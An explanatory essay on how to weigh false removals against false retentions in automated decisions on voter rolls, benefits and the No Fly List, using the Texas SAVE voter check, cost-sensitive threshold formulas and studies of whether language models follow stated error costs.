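# False removals and false retentions: setting error costs in automated decisions on voter rolls, benefits and no-fly lists

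## The two errors and the three kinds of decision

Governments use automated systems to help decide who belongs on the lists that determine who may vote, who receives a benefit and who may not board a plane. These systems compare people's records with other databases, or rank people by how likely they are to be ineligible, and flag some of them for action. Two kinds of error can result, since an eligible person may lose their place or an ineligible person may keep theirs. With a given system and given data, reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other, and the two rarely do equal harm.

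Anthony Nel was eligible to vote but lost his place on the voter roll. He came to the United States from South Africa in 2004, aged eight, and became a citizen automatically in 2013, when his parents naturalised. He has voted in Texas since 2016. In 2025 Texas ran its whole voter list, more than 18 million people, through SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a federal tool for checking citizenship and immigration status. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* reports that Nel was one of 2,724 people whom the state then listed as "potential noncitizens". That autumn, after voting early in the November election, he opened a letter from the voter registrar of Denton County giving him thirty days to prove his citizenship. In a sworn statement to a federal court, the *Declaration of Anthony Nel* (2026), he said that the only document he had from the county's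 list of documents was a US passport, which had expired in July 2023. He applied for a new one and received it on 10 December, but the county had already cancelled his registration.

The error probably came from an old Social Security record, since SAVE draws on the Social Security Administration's files. Nel got his Social Security number in 2012, as a permanent resident, and when he called the agency in December 2025, an employee told him that its files still listed him as a noncitizen. Part of the delay that followed was Nel's own choice. The county would have accepted a copy of his passport by email, mail or fax, but he did not trust those channels and wanted to show it in person, so he was still off the roll at the end of January 2026. The county eventually reinstated him on the basis of the new passport, according to Common Cause's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026),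 filed in a lawsuit that Nel joined with the voting-rights organisation.

### Naming the errors

Nel's case was a *false removal*, in which officials, or the system they rely on, take an eligible person off the voter roll, cut off their benefits or bar them from flying. In a *false retention*, they keep an ineligible person on the roll or on benefits, or leave them off the no-fly list.

| Decision | False removal | False retention |
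|---|---|---|
| Voter roll | An eligible voter loses their registration | Someone who may not vote stays registered |
| Benefit | A claimant who qualifies loses the payment | A claimant who does not qualify goes on receiving it |
| No-fly list | A traveller who does not belong on the list cannot board | Someone who does belong on the list can still board |

An election office excludes people by deleting their names from the voter roll, whereas a security agency excludes them by adding their names to the no-fly list. The definitions of false removal and false retention therefore depend on whether a person can vote, collect benefits or fly, regardless of whether a name is added or deleted.

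Statisticians normally call one of these errors a false positive and the other a false negative, but which is which depends on what the system is looking for. Even within an airport, "false positive" can refer to opposite mistakes. Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, studied boarding gates where a camera compares each traveller's face with photographs of the people due on the flight. A match opens the gate, so a false positive lets someone board who has no right to. In a check against the no-fly list, a match keeps the traveller off the plane, so a false positive means a passenger is wrongly turned away.

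The same mistake can also go by both names. Common Cause's complaint uses "false positives" for qualified voters whom a system wrongly marks as ineligible. Forum Together's *Error Rates in E-Verify*, which concerns the federal system that employers use to check whether new staff may work in the United States, uses "false negatives" for people whom the system failed to confirm at first and who then successfully contested the result. Both groups are eligible people whom a database misclassified. "False removal" and "false retention" avoid this confusion because each term describes what happens to the person.

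### The three decisions

An election office compares its roll of registered voters with other records to find people who have died, moved away or never qualified. If the records suggest that someone is ineligible, the office can write to them, look further or cancel the registration. Nel was flagged by the citizenship check, which SAVE performs by searching federal records for each voter's status.

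A benefits agency decides whether a claimant qualifies and whether the amount is right. It may compare the claimant's declaration with other agencies' records, apply fixed rules for spotting fraud, or rank claims by risk and investigate the riskiest. The agency may then pay less, pay nothing or demand money back.

The US government's No Fly List names people whom airlines must not carry on commercial flights (Congressional Research Service, *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List*, 2016). The Secure Flight program compares passenger data from the airlines with the government's watchlists, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the program. A traveller whom it matches to the No Fly List is not allowed to board.

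### Flag, check and removal

Official statements often fail to distinguish between flags, checks, notices and removals. A *flag* is a system's mark that a person may be ineligible. An official may then check other evidence, or send the person a notice asking for proof. Removal takes away the registration, the payment or the seat on the plane.

The difference between a flag and a finding matters when someone quotes a number. In December 2025 Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general for civil rights, said in a video that a check of 47.5 million voter records had turned up "several thousand noncitizens" enrolled to vote. NPR asked the Justice Department and the agency that runs SAVE whether these were confirmed or potential noncitizens. The department declined to comment and the agency did not answer, so readers can't tell whether the figure counts flags, findings or a mixture.

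On paper, Texas did keep the steps separate. Jane Nelson, the secretary of state, wrote to one county that SAVE's results counted as strong matches, but that she had told counties to treat them as weak matches so that each would investigate for itself. She did not specify what an investigation had to include. The Texas Tribune reported that Travis County began looking into each flagged person before it mailed any notices. The head of the state's association of county election officials told NPR that most counties relied on the mailed notice and that few people answered. State law requires officials to cancel the registration of anyone who does not reply within thirty days, or whose notice comes back with no forwarding address.

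A notice on its own is a weak check because it mostly measures whether the person opens the letter and has the right papers to hand. Officials get no reply from a citizen who has moved house or from a noncitizen who has nothing to send, so they can't tell the two apart. Frank Phillips, who runs elections in Denton County, feared that letters would go undelivered or unanswered and that citizens would lose registrations they ought to keep, The Texas Tribune reported.

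A stronger check uses evidence from a different source than the flag. Checking Nel's Social Security file again would only have repeated the mistake, but his passport record would have exposed it. Texas had such a source in its driving-licence records. In July 2026 it told counties to reinstate voters whose licence records showed that they had already provided proof of citizenship (Contreras, 2026, *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*). The check worked, but it came too late to prevent the removal of anyone a county had already struck off.

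For federal benefits, the law sets the order of steps. The Social Security Administration (1997) instructs its staff to verify the data independently and give the person advance notice before acting against anyone because of a computer match. The verification rule does not apply when the agency's Data Integrity Board has determined that the step is unnecessary. The same law entitles people to contest the accuracy of the information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*.

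With the No Fly List, a false removal (wrongly barring someone from flying) has two sources. An agency can list someone who does not belong there, or keep them listed after the reason has gone. Airport screening can also confuse a traveller with a different person who is on the list. HSToday's *GAO: 7 Ways to Check Your Status on the Terrorism Watchlist* mentions both problems. They can feel the same to a passenger at the gate, but they need different fixes. Better matching of names and birth dates helps a traveller who is mistaken for someone on the list, but not one whom an agency listed by mistake.

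### Why rare ineligibility produces so many wrong flags

Some systems return only match or no match. Others give each person a *score*, which ranks people by how likely they are to be ineligible. Many scores provide only this ranking. A score of 0.3 can be read as a 30% chance of being ineligible only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the people who score 0.3 are ineligible.

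Whoever runs the system also needs a *threshold*, the score or degree of evidence above which it acts. Lowering the threshold catches more ineligible people but also flags more eligible ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests, for example, that a good setting for a phone that recognises its owner might let a stranger in once in 10,000 attempts and lock the owner out once in 100,000. The software does not determine those rates. Grother and colleagues likewise treat the tolerable rate of wrong matches at the boarding gate as essentially a policy question. The answer should depend on the consequences of each error.

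*Precision* is the share of flagged people who are ineligible. It depends partly on the *base rate*, which is the share of everyone checked who are ineligible, and it can be far lower than a system's overall accuracy suggests.

Take 100,000 people, of whom 1% are ineligible. A screen catches 90% of the ineligible and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
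| Ineligible | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Eligible | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

The screen is right about 97,920 people out of 100,000, or 98% of the time. Yet only 900 of its 2,880 flags are correct, which is a precision of 31%. More than two out of three flagged people are eligible. (Overall accuracy is a poor guide here in any case, since a screen that flagged nobody at all would be right 99% of the time.)

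This is because there are 99 eligible people for every ineligible one, so 2% of the eligible group is more people than 90% of the ineligible group. Before any flag, the odds that a person is ineligible are 1 to 99. A flag is strong evidence, since an ineligible person is 45 times as likely as an eligible one to get it (90% against 2%). But because the odds start so low, a flag raises them only to 45 to 99, which is a 31% probability that the person is ineligible.

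The same screen's precision depends heavily on the base rate. If 10% of the 100,000 were ineligible, the screen would produce 9,000 correct flags and 1,800 wrong ones, a precision of 83%. If 0.1% were, it would produce 90 correct flags and 1,998 wrong ones, a precision of 4%. A vendor who measured a tool on a group with many ineligible people can therefore quote an accurate precision figure that is badly misleading for a voter roll.

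A small number of flags doesn't show that the flags are accurate, either. Texas flagged about 0.015% of its voters, so even if every flag had been wrong, SAVE would have wrongly flagged only about one voter in 6,600, far below the 2% in the example. But noncitizens on the roll may be just as rare, and precision is the share of the 2,724 flagged voters who were in fact noncitizens, which can't be determined from the flags alone.

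A wrong flag becomes a false removal only if the later steps fail to correct it. Suppose the agency in the example writes to all 2,880 flagged people and removes everyone who fails to prove eligibility, and that half of the eligible people prove it in time. The agency then removes 900 ineligible people and 990 eligible ones. If it had acted on the flag alone, it would have removed all 1,980 eligible people. Either way, it does not remove the 100 ineligible people whom the screen missed, because it acts only on people who were flagged.

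### Who bears each error

A false removal harms one person. Nel paid to renew a passport, mainly because of the county's letter, and began checking the county's website to see whether he was still registered. He expects to keep checking, since the next bulk search may well flag him again. A benefits claimant who is wrongly cut off may miss a rent payment, and a traveller who is wrongly barred from a flight may miss a funeral.

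The harm from a false retention is mostly spread across the public. One ineligible ballot dilutes millions of others by a minute amount, and taxpayers share the cost of an overpayment. Aviation fits this pattern less well, because everyone who flies shares the risk but an attack would harm the people aboard one plane and those beneath it. Sometimes the retained person is harmed too. A noncitizen who stays on the roll and votes can be prosecuted. *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (Contreras, 2026) reports charges that state and federal officials announced in September 2026.

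This difference makes the two costs hard to compare. An agency can ask someone who went two months without a payment how that affected them. Nobody can describe the effect of one ineligible registration among 18 million in the same way, so its cost has to come from an estimate or a political judgement.

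## How error costs set a removal threshold

Once an agency has decided how much worse a false removal is than a false retention, it can use a short formula to convert that judgement into a removal threshold. Elkan (2001) gave a general version for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and the reasoning requires only school algebra.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

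Let q be the probability that a person is ineligible, R the cost of a false removal and K the cost of a false retention. Removing the person is a mistake only if they are eligible, which has probability 1 − q, so removal has an expected cost of (1 − q)R. Keeping them is a mistake only if they are ineligible, so keeping them has an expected cost of qK. Removal is the better choice when

(1 − q)R < qK.

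Adding qR to both sides gives R < q(R + K), and dividing by R + K gives the rule:

remove only if q > R / (R + K).

The agency needs to know only the cost ratio, R divided by K, to set the threshold. It does not need R and K separately, because doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged.

| Cost ratio | Remove only if q is above | Ineligible people per eligible person at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
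| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 300 | 0.997 | 300 |

The last column expresses the same rule as odds, which are often easier to work with. If one false removal is as bad as ten false retentions, the agency should remove people only where at least ten are ineligible for each one who is eligible. So it should keep someone who is 85% likely to be ineligible. Elkan similarly notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

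The base rate does not appear in the formula because q already accounts for it. In the earlier example, a flagged person had a 31% chance of being ineligible, which is below the threshold even at a cost ratio of 1.

Elkan's version has four costs, since correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. R is the extra cost of removing an eligible person instead of keeping them, and K is the extra cost of keeping an ineligible person instead of removing them. Elkan warns that all four costs must be measured from the same baseline, and found inconsistent baselines in the cost table of a published credit-scoring data set. A benefits agency could easily make a similar mistake by recording a $500 loss when it wrongly keeps a claimant on and a $500 saving when it correctly cuts the same claimant off. This counts the same $500 twice, which doubles K, reduces a cost ratio of 10 to 5, and lowers the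 threshold from 0.91 to 0.83.

R also depends on whose costs it counts. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses one cost table for the decision-maker and another for the people it decides about, and the decision-maker's break-even point depends only on its own table. If a benefits agency counted only its own budget, wrongly cutting off an eligible claimant would save it money, so R would be negative. Elkan shows that the cheapest policy in such a case is to treat everyone alike, which here would mean removing every claimant.

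### Why the score has to be a probability

The formula compares a probability with a threshold, so it fails when the score is not a probability. Suppose 100 people each have a score of 0.95, but only 60 are ineligible. An agency that counts a false removal as 10 times as costly as a false retention has a threshold of about 0.91, so it removes all 100. If a false retention costs one unit, the 40 false removals cost 400 units, whereas keeping everyone would have cost 60.

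Such a score may still rank people well. Elkan describes this pattern in naive Bayes classifiers, simple statistical models that tend to rank people correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For these classifiers, the remedy is to keep the ranking and find by experiment the score at which the real probability reaches the threshold.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tests whether training on feedback inflates or reorders the probabilities of language models that predict the results of actions. If the training inflates the probabilities but keeps them in order, decisions get worse under the old threshold but not under one chosen for the new scores. If the training scrambles the order, a new threshold cannot undo the damage. An agency that updates its scoring model but keeps last year's threshold risks the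 first problem, even if the new model ranks people just as well.

Moving a model to a population with a different base rate can also spoil its calibration. An 83% probability of ineligibility that was correct where 10% of people were ineligible should fall to 31% where only 1% are, for the same reason that the earlier screen lost precision. Elkan proves a formula for this correction, which holds only if the model's inputs have the same distribution among ineligible people in both populations, and likewise among eligible people.

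High cost ratios make calibration hard to verify. With a ratio of 300, the agency has to distinguish a probability of 0.997 from one of 0.99, which is odds of only 99 to 1. To show with 95% confidence that at least 300 in every 301 people in a group are ineligible, it would have to review a random sample of about 900 and find no one eligible. Few screening programmes are likely to flag enough people for that, let alone investigate them thoroughly enough to be sure of the answer.

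### Putting the ratio into training

An agency can also apply the cost ratio earlier, while training the model. Standard training is designed to minimize the number of mistakes and counts every mistake equally, so anyone who uses it has chosen a cost ratio of 1, usually without meaning to. Elkan notes that the resulting classifiers implicitly use a probability threshold of 0.5.

To change the ratio, the developer gives more weight to mistakes about eligible people. Elkan's theorem implies that each eligible person in the training data should have a weight equal to the cost ratio if the classifier uses a threshold of 0.5. With a ratio of 10, each counts as ten people. The developer needs to know the ratio before training and has to retrain the model whenever it changes.

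Elkan proved the theorem but advised against relying on it, because reweighting has little effect on how Bayesian models and decision trees learn. It is better to train on the data as they are and apply the threshold afterwards. In a compatible result, Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, found that resampling the data, moving the threshold and changing the cost table all gave classifiers on the same ROC curve, which shows the combinations of the two error rates a model can reach. Each method selected a point on the curve without improving the curve itself.

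*Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (Babii, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is more favourable to weighting. It proves that, under fairly mild conditions, weighting leads to valid decisions with logistic regression, boosting and neural networks. This conflicts little with Elkan's main objection, which is that weighting is unnecessary when the model already gives good probabilities.

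Someone who later runs a weighted system can mistakenly apply the weight twice. In a model trained with a weight of 10, a score of 0.5 already corresponds to a real probability of 0.91. If an official who does not know this applies the 0.91 threshold to the weighted score, the system removes people only above a real probability of 0.99, as if a false removal were 100 times as bad as a false retention.

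### Capping the rate of false removals

Some agencies may be unable to agree on a cost ratio but willing to cap the share of eligible people who are removed. They can use Neyman-Pearson classification, which keeps one error rate under a cap and makes the other as low as the cap allows. The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) contrasts this with the cost-based approach, which requires known costs and does not guarantee that either error rate stays below a chosen level.

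Lowering the threshold until the measured rate of false removals reaches a cap often leaves the true rate above the cap. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrate this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 1,000 cases each and tuned a classifier on each one to a 5% cap. Only about half of the classifiers had a true error rate below 5%, because a rate measured on a sample is as likely to be too low as too high. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on part of the data, did no better.

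To cap the share of eligible people wrongly removed, a developer can set aside some people known to be eligible, whom the model has not seen in training, and sort them by score. The threshold is the lowest of those scores at which the chance of exceeding the cap is acceptably small, say 5%. The binomial distribution gives that chance exactly. The method works with any model that produces a score, calibrated or not, but it needs enough people known to be eligible. If the acceptable chance is 5%, a 5% cap requires at least 59 of them, and a 0.1% cap requires at least 2,995.

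Even a low cap on the error rate among eligible people can permit many false removals. Texas has more than 18 million registered voters, nearly all of them presumably eligible, so a 5% cap would allow around 900,000 false removals and a 0.1% cap around 18,000. As the earlier screen showed, a low error rate among eligible people does not guarantee high precision. Rava and Gang (2026) point out in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* that high precision can also coexist with a high error rate among eligible people.

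A cap on false removals also puts no limit on false retentions. Rava and Gang used data on US defendants from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and split the data at random 1,000 times. When they capped one error rate at 25%, the other was typically well above 25%. When defendants who reoffend and those who don't overlap this much in the data, no threshold can keep both error rates within 25% if the system has to decide every case.

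### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Rava and Gang therefore let the system leave some cases undecided. Both error rates among the decided cases were then typically under 25%, but someone else had to settle the rest. They trace the idea to earlier work on a "reject option", including a 1970 paper by Chow.

The cost formula extends to this option. Let D be the cost of having a person check a case, and assume for now that the check always finds the truth. A check is better than either automatic decision when D is less than both qK and (1 − q)R, which happens when q lies between D/K and 1 − D/R. If the cost ratio is 10 and a check costs half as much as a false retention, the agency should leave alone anyone below 0.50, check anyone between 0.50 and 0.95, and remove without a check only above 0.95. The option to check therefore raises the threshold for automatic removal from 0.91 to 0.95.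 If a check cost more than 0.91 times as much as a false retention, no case would be worth checking, and the agency would return to a single threshold.

Even a real check can give the wrong answer, as one that relied on Anthony Nel's Social Security file would have. And if an agency stops a payment before investigating, an eligible claimant suffers much of the harm of a false removal before the case is formally decided.

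A probability near the threshold is one reason to have a person review a case. Another is that the estimate itself may be unreliable. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 models on different samples of the COMPAS data. All 100 gave the same prediction for one defendant, but they split evenly over another, so that defendant's prediction depended on which sample the developer used. In a larger test with a different type of model, the predictions for nearly a quarter of the people were about as arbitrary as a coin toss. A developer who trains only one model can't see this, because that model returns a definite answer for everyone.

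Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built this kind of doubt into a cost-based rule. They studied donated kidneys in the United States, nearly 30% of which are never transplanted, and asked when a hard-to-place kidney should bypass the normal waiting-list order. They set the cost of bypassing the order unnecessarily at half the cost of risking a wasted kidney. At that ratio, a kidney should bypass the order if its chance of acceptance within the first 100 offers is below two-thirds.

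The system acts only when the 99% confidence interval for that chance is entirely above or entirely below two-thirds. It runs two simple models and defers if their results conflict or if neither meets that test. It decided 93.5% of 21,574 test kidneys and deferred the other 6.5%. A more complex model decided the deferred cases, so the result indicates how many cases would reach human reviewers, but not how well they would decide them.

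### Reading an existing system backwards

Many systems have no stated cost ratio, but their results still show which ratios could justify them. The screen in the earlier example flagged 900 people correctly and 1,980 wrongly. Removing everyone it flagged would avoid 900 false retentions and cause 1,980 false removals, which does more good than harm only if 1,980R is less than 900K. The cost ratio, R/K, would have to be below the *break-even ratio* of 900/1,980, or about 0.45. An agency would therefore be right to remove everyone on this list only if it thought a false removal was less than half as bad as a false retention.

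In the same example, the later check by notice cut the false removals to 990, which raised the break-even ratio to 0.91. Someone who thought the two errors equally bad should still have objected. The same calculation can also start from a cost ratio and give the largest acceptable number of false removals. With a cost ratio of 10, removing all 2,724 voters whom Texas flagged would have been justified only if at most 247 of them were citizens. With a ratio of 300, the limit would be nine.

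The break-even ratio is an average over all flags, so it can hide a bad threshold. Suppose the screen also produces a score, which sorts the 2,880 flags into three bands. The last two columns show the net benefit of removing everyone in each band and the bands above it, counting each avoided false retention as one unit.

| Score band | Ineligible | Eligible | Odds in the band | Net benefit, cost ratio 0.4 | Net benefit, cost ratio 10 |
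|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 20 | 25 to 1 | 492 | 300 |
| Middle | 300 | 160 | 1.9 to 1 | 728 | −1,000 |
| Low | 100 | 1,800 | 0.06 to 1 | 108 | −18,900 |

For an agency with a cost ratio of 0.4, removing all 2,880 people does more good than harm, because the overall odds are 0.45. But stopping after the middle band would do almost seven times as much good. The low band adds 100 correct removals and 1,800 false ones, and the total is still positive only because the gains from the other two bands outweigh this harm. The agency should therefore keep lowering the threshold only while the odds among the next people on the list exceed the cost ratio. With a ratio of 10, it should remove only the high band.

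The odds that a person at the threshold is ineligible are therefore a better guide to how a system's designers have implicitly weighed the two errors. Removing people in the low band makes sense only if a false removal is considered less than 6% as bad as a false retention. The same calculation gives the relative weight implied by a Neyman-Pearson cap, because the cap also sets a threshold score, and people at that score have some odds of being ineligible.

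This test doesn't work for a database match that returns only yes or no, because there is no score to divide into bands. Only the average across all flags is available until someone finds another way to separate them, as Texas eventually did with its driving-licence records.

### When staffing sets the threshold

An agency with a ranked list may start at the top and work down until its investigators run out of time. The costs of the two errors play no part in this *capacity cut-off*. With staff for 520 cases, the agency in the table would stop at the end of the high band, where 25 people are ineligible for every one who is eligible. With staff for 2,880, it would continue into a band where only one person in 19 is ineligible, even though the error costs had not changed.

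Setting the cut-off by staff capacity is less worrying when the list only decides whom to investigate, because investigators have limited time and it is sensible to spend it on the likeliest cases. But that cut-off doesn't indicate who should lose their place. An agency that treats "selected for investigation" as "probably ineligible" is letting its staffing level determine how much evidence it needs to remove someone. Capacity works better as a second limit. The agency can work down the list until it runs out of staff or the next case no longer justifies the cost of a check, whichever comes first.

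### When costs differ from person to person

So far R and K have been the same for everyone, which is rarely realistic. Wrongly continuing a claimant's benefits costs more if the payment is large, and wrongly ending them does more harm if the claimant has no savings. For a voter, a false removal is much worse in the month before an election than in the month after, when there is time to correct it.

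When error costs differ between people, each person has their own threshold. Babii and colleagues write it as a function of the person's characteristics, which in the notation used here is still R/(R + K), with that person's R and K. Suppose that half of an agency's claimants are better off, with a cost ratio R/K of 5, and half are vulnerable, with a ratio of 35. If the agency used the average ratio of 20 to set a single threshold, it would be 0.95. The agency would then remove a vulnerable claimant with a 96% chance of being ineligible, although the right threshold for that person is 0.97. It would also keep a better-off claimant with a 90% chance of being ineligible, although the right threshold for that person is 0.83.

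Setting a threshold for each person requires estimates of that person's error costs, and researchers differ on how to get them. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001), a message describing work with Zadrozny, Elkan treats each person's costs, like the probabilities, as unknowns to estimate from data. Babii and colleagues expect a policymaker to supply the costs. Their approach also allows a policymaker to put extra weight on mistakes that affect a disadvantaged group. Two people with the same score could then receive different decisions, which some people would regard as fair and others as discrimination. The calculation can be set up to follow either view, so it can't be used to decide which is right.

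### Whether language models follow stated error costs

An official who uses a language model to assess case files can write the cost ratio into its instructions, but whether the model acts on the ratio has to be tested. The most informative test so far comes from medicine. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models read 1,248 written cases and judged whether each patient needed emergency care. Referring a patient to the emergency department corresponds to a removal, and an unnecessary referral corresponds to a false removal.

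The researchers tested six models at three levels of reasoning, for 18 configurations in all. In one query, each model estimated the probability of an emergency. In separate queries, it made a decision, either with no stated costs or with one of seven cost ratios. These ranged from a missed emergency being 100 times as bad as an unnecessary referral to the reverse. From the probabilities and decisions, the researchers calculated the ratio each model had in effect used. One can similarly infer the ratio implicit in a removal system from its decisions.

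GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning hardly responded to the instructions. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. For example, they fell short when an unnecessary referral was set to be ten times as bad as a missed emergency, which corresponds to a removal cost ratio of 10. The study did not test a ratio as high as 300.

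When no costs were stated, the models' implied cost ratios differed widely and changed with the level of reasoning. Yamin and colleagues connect this to ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. An earlier evaluation found that it caught only 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other patients. They could not test the service, so they used GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it. Telling the model that a missed emergency was five or ten times worse than an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The model was already good at ranking patients by risk, so much of the problem seems to have been the unstated cost ratio.

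Most of the models were poorly calibrated, however. The study suggests choosing a threshold using cases that experts have reviewed, then applying it to the model's probability outside the model. This approach also suits removal decisions, and it works as long as the model ranks people well and the relationship between its scores and the truth stays stable. It also gives auditors a threshold to inspect, which an instruction in a prompt does not.

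Asking a model for its error-cost ratio is less reliable than calculating the ratio from its decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods using versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 on four diagnosis tasks. The ratios the models gave when asked accounted for between 24% and 60% of their decisions, depending on the model and the wording. Ratios calculated from the decisions accounted for 61% to 82%. When the researchers stated the costs, the models' decisions usually shifted towards them, but a minority of results shifted in the opposite direction.

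Small models did worse, though an agency might prefer them because it can run them on its own computers without sending personal records elsewhere. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six small models on 200 cases from 20 data sets, using five pairs of error costs and eight ways of describing the decision. When asked for just a probability and an action, every model chose actions that contradicted its stated probability in between a quarter and a half of its decisions. Mentioning the error costs also shifted the probabilities, although the evidence had not changed, so an agency that raised those costs could also alter the model's estimate of the facts.

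Extra training helped considerably. The three strongest models, trained to work through the costs step by step, misapplied them in fewer than 2% of cases when the decision came in a familiar form, but made more mistakes with unfamiliar forms. The researchers also withheld one or both costs from half of the prompts, which left no threshold to apply, so the right response was to decline to decide. Before training, when asked for a direct answer, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of prompts. After training, they did so in 85% to 99.7%.

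## Where a cost ratio can come from

The threshold formula works with any cost ratio, so an agency has to find the ratio elsewhere. It can take one from a legal standard of proof, estimate the harm each error causes, or ask the public which error is worse. The resulting ratios differ widely. One American survey, read literally, gives 0.19, while a famous maxim of criminal law gives 10.

### Standards of proof as ratios

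A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before a court rules against someone. If the standard is a probability t, solving the threshold formula for the cost ratio gives t/(1 − t). In most civil cases, a claim must be more likely than not to be true, so t is 0.5 and the ratio is 1, meaning that the two errors count as equally bad.

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Bystranowski and Hannikainen (2023) treat this as the best-known statement of a basic commitment in criminal law, that convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty.

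| Standard | Probability needed | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 0.50 | 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence, if that means 75% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Blackstone's maxim | 0.91 | 10 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt, if that means 99% | 0.99 | 99 |

The 75% and 99% are only illustrations, since courts have not fixed percentages for those standards.

Translating a standard of proof into a cost ratio assumes that judges and legislators set each standard to minimize the total cost of errors. They may have had other reasons, such as making the side that holds the records produce them. The translation also assumes that every case under one standard has the same error costs, although the civil standard covers both a dispute over a garden fence and a claim that would bankrupt a family.

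Blackstone's maxim is also ambiguous, because it could be about how much worse one error is than the other or about how many of each a system should produce. These two ratios can differ. In the earlier example with score bands, an agency with a cost ratio of 10 would remove 20 eligible people and keep 500 ineligible ones, which is 25 false retentions for every false removal. A more accurate score would give different numbers at the same cost ratio.

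Economists who study deterrence start from a ratio of 1. *In Dubio Pro Reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) reports that, in the standard model, convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much, at the margin, as acquitting a guilty one. People have a reason to obey the law because the guilty can expect worse treatment than the innocent, and both errors narrow that gap. Similarly, a claimant has less reason to report their income honestly if honest claimants lose their payments too. Anyone who prefers a ratio of 10 therefore needs a reason besides deterrence, and the obvious one is the harm to the innocent person.

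A standard of proof protects people only if the agency is the one that has to meet it. Denton County instead left it to Anthony Nel to prove his citizenship. In the earlier example of removal by notice, someone who failed to prove their eligibility was only 48% likely to be ineligible. That would not satisfy even the more-likely-than-not standard. (The No Fly List uses reasonable suspicion, which implies a ratio below 1 if it means a probability below one half.)

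### What an agency can put a price on

Benefits decisions are the easiest of the three to price, because both errors involve money. A false retention costs the overpayment, less whatever the agency recovers. Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar (2023), in *Screen Now, Save Later?*, estimate that screening applications for US pandemic loans reduced fraud losses by at least $744 million. They also infer that the paperwork put no undue burden on legitimate firms. An agency that can find a check like that should use it before accepting more of one error to reduce the other.

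The harder step is comparing a dollar that an eligible person loses with a dollar that goes to the wrong person. Gaduh, Hanna and Olken (2023), in *The Marginal Disutility from Corruption in Social Programs*, made this comparison for cash transfers in Indonesia. The typical recipient consumes about half as much as the average Indonesian, and they valued an extra dollar about four times as highly for someone who consumes half as much. They also assumed that raising a dollar in tax costs society $1.30, and that corrupt officials consume as much as the typical government employee. On those assumptions, $1 less for recipients does as much harm as $1.70 more lost to corruption, so the cost ratio is 1.7. If corrupt officials consumed ten times as much as the typical government employee, the ratio would be 1.3.

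Those ratios are per dollar, but a removal threshold needs a ratio per person, and converting one to the other can reverse which error counts as worse. Suppose a wrongly removed claimant gets the payment back after two months, while a wrongly retained one keeps it for twelve. The ratio per person is then 1.7 × 2/12, or 0.28, and the agency should remove anyone who is more than 22% likely to be ineligible. But this counts only the payments. If two missed payments lead to an eviction, the harm could be many times larger than the sum lost. And an ineligible claimant may well be poorer than a corrupt official, which would make the false retention less harmful.

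Votes have no lawful market price, but an analyst could value them by their effect on election results. Losing a valid ballot and adding an invalid one can each move the margin by one, so the ratio would depend on turnout in each group. If 60% of wrongly removed citizens would have voted, and 5% of wrongly retained noncitizens would, a false removal counts 12 times as much as a false retention. This calculation leaves out most of what Nel lost. A citizen in a safe district is still wronged by losing a ballot, even if it would probably never change a result. The calculation also ignores the damage to public confidence when a noncitizen is found to have voted.

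Pricing the errors helps least with the No Fly List. A false retention here means leaving off someone who belongs on the list, which nearly always does no harm but could lead to hundreds of deaths. Suppose an attack would kill 200 people and an analyst values each life at $10 million. If the person left off has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack, the expected cost is $2,000. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is $200,000. Few analysts could say with confidence which is closer. When someone is wrongly listed, analysts can price an unused ticket but not the freedom to visit a dying parent.

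### Limits and prices

Some people would object to putting any number on the loss of a vote. With a cost ratio of 300, an agency may remove one citizen for every 300 noncitizens. That citizen gets almost nothing in return, while everyone else's vote is diluted very slightly less. If officials can override a right whenever enough other people each gain a little, the right gives its holder little protection. On this view, the right to vote limits what officials may do, and they should not weigh it against the harm from false retentions.

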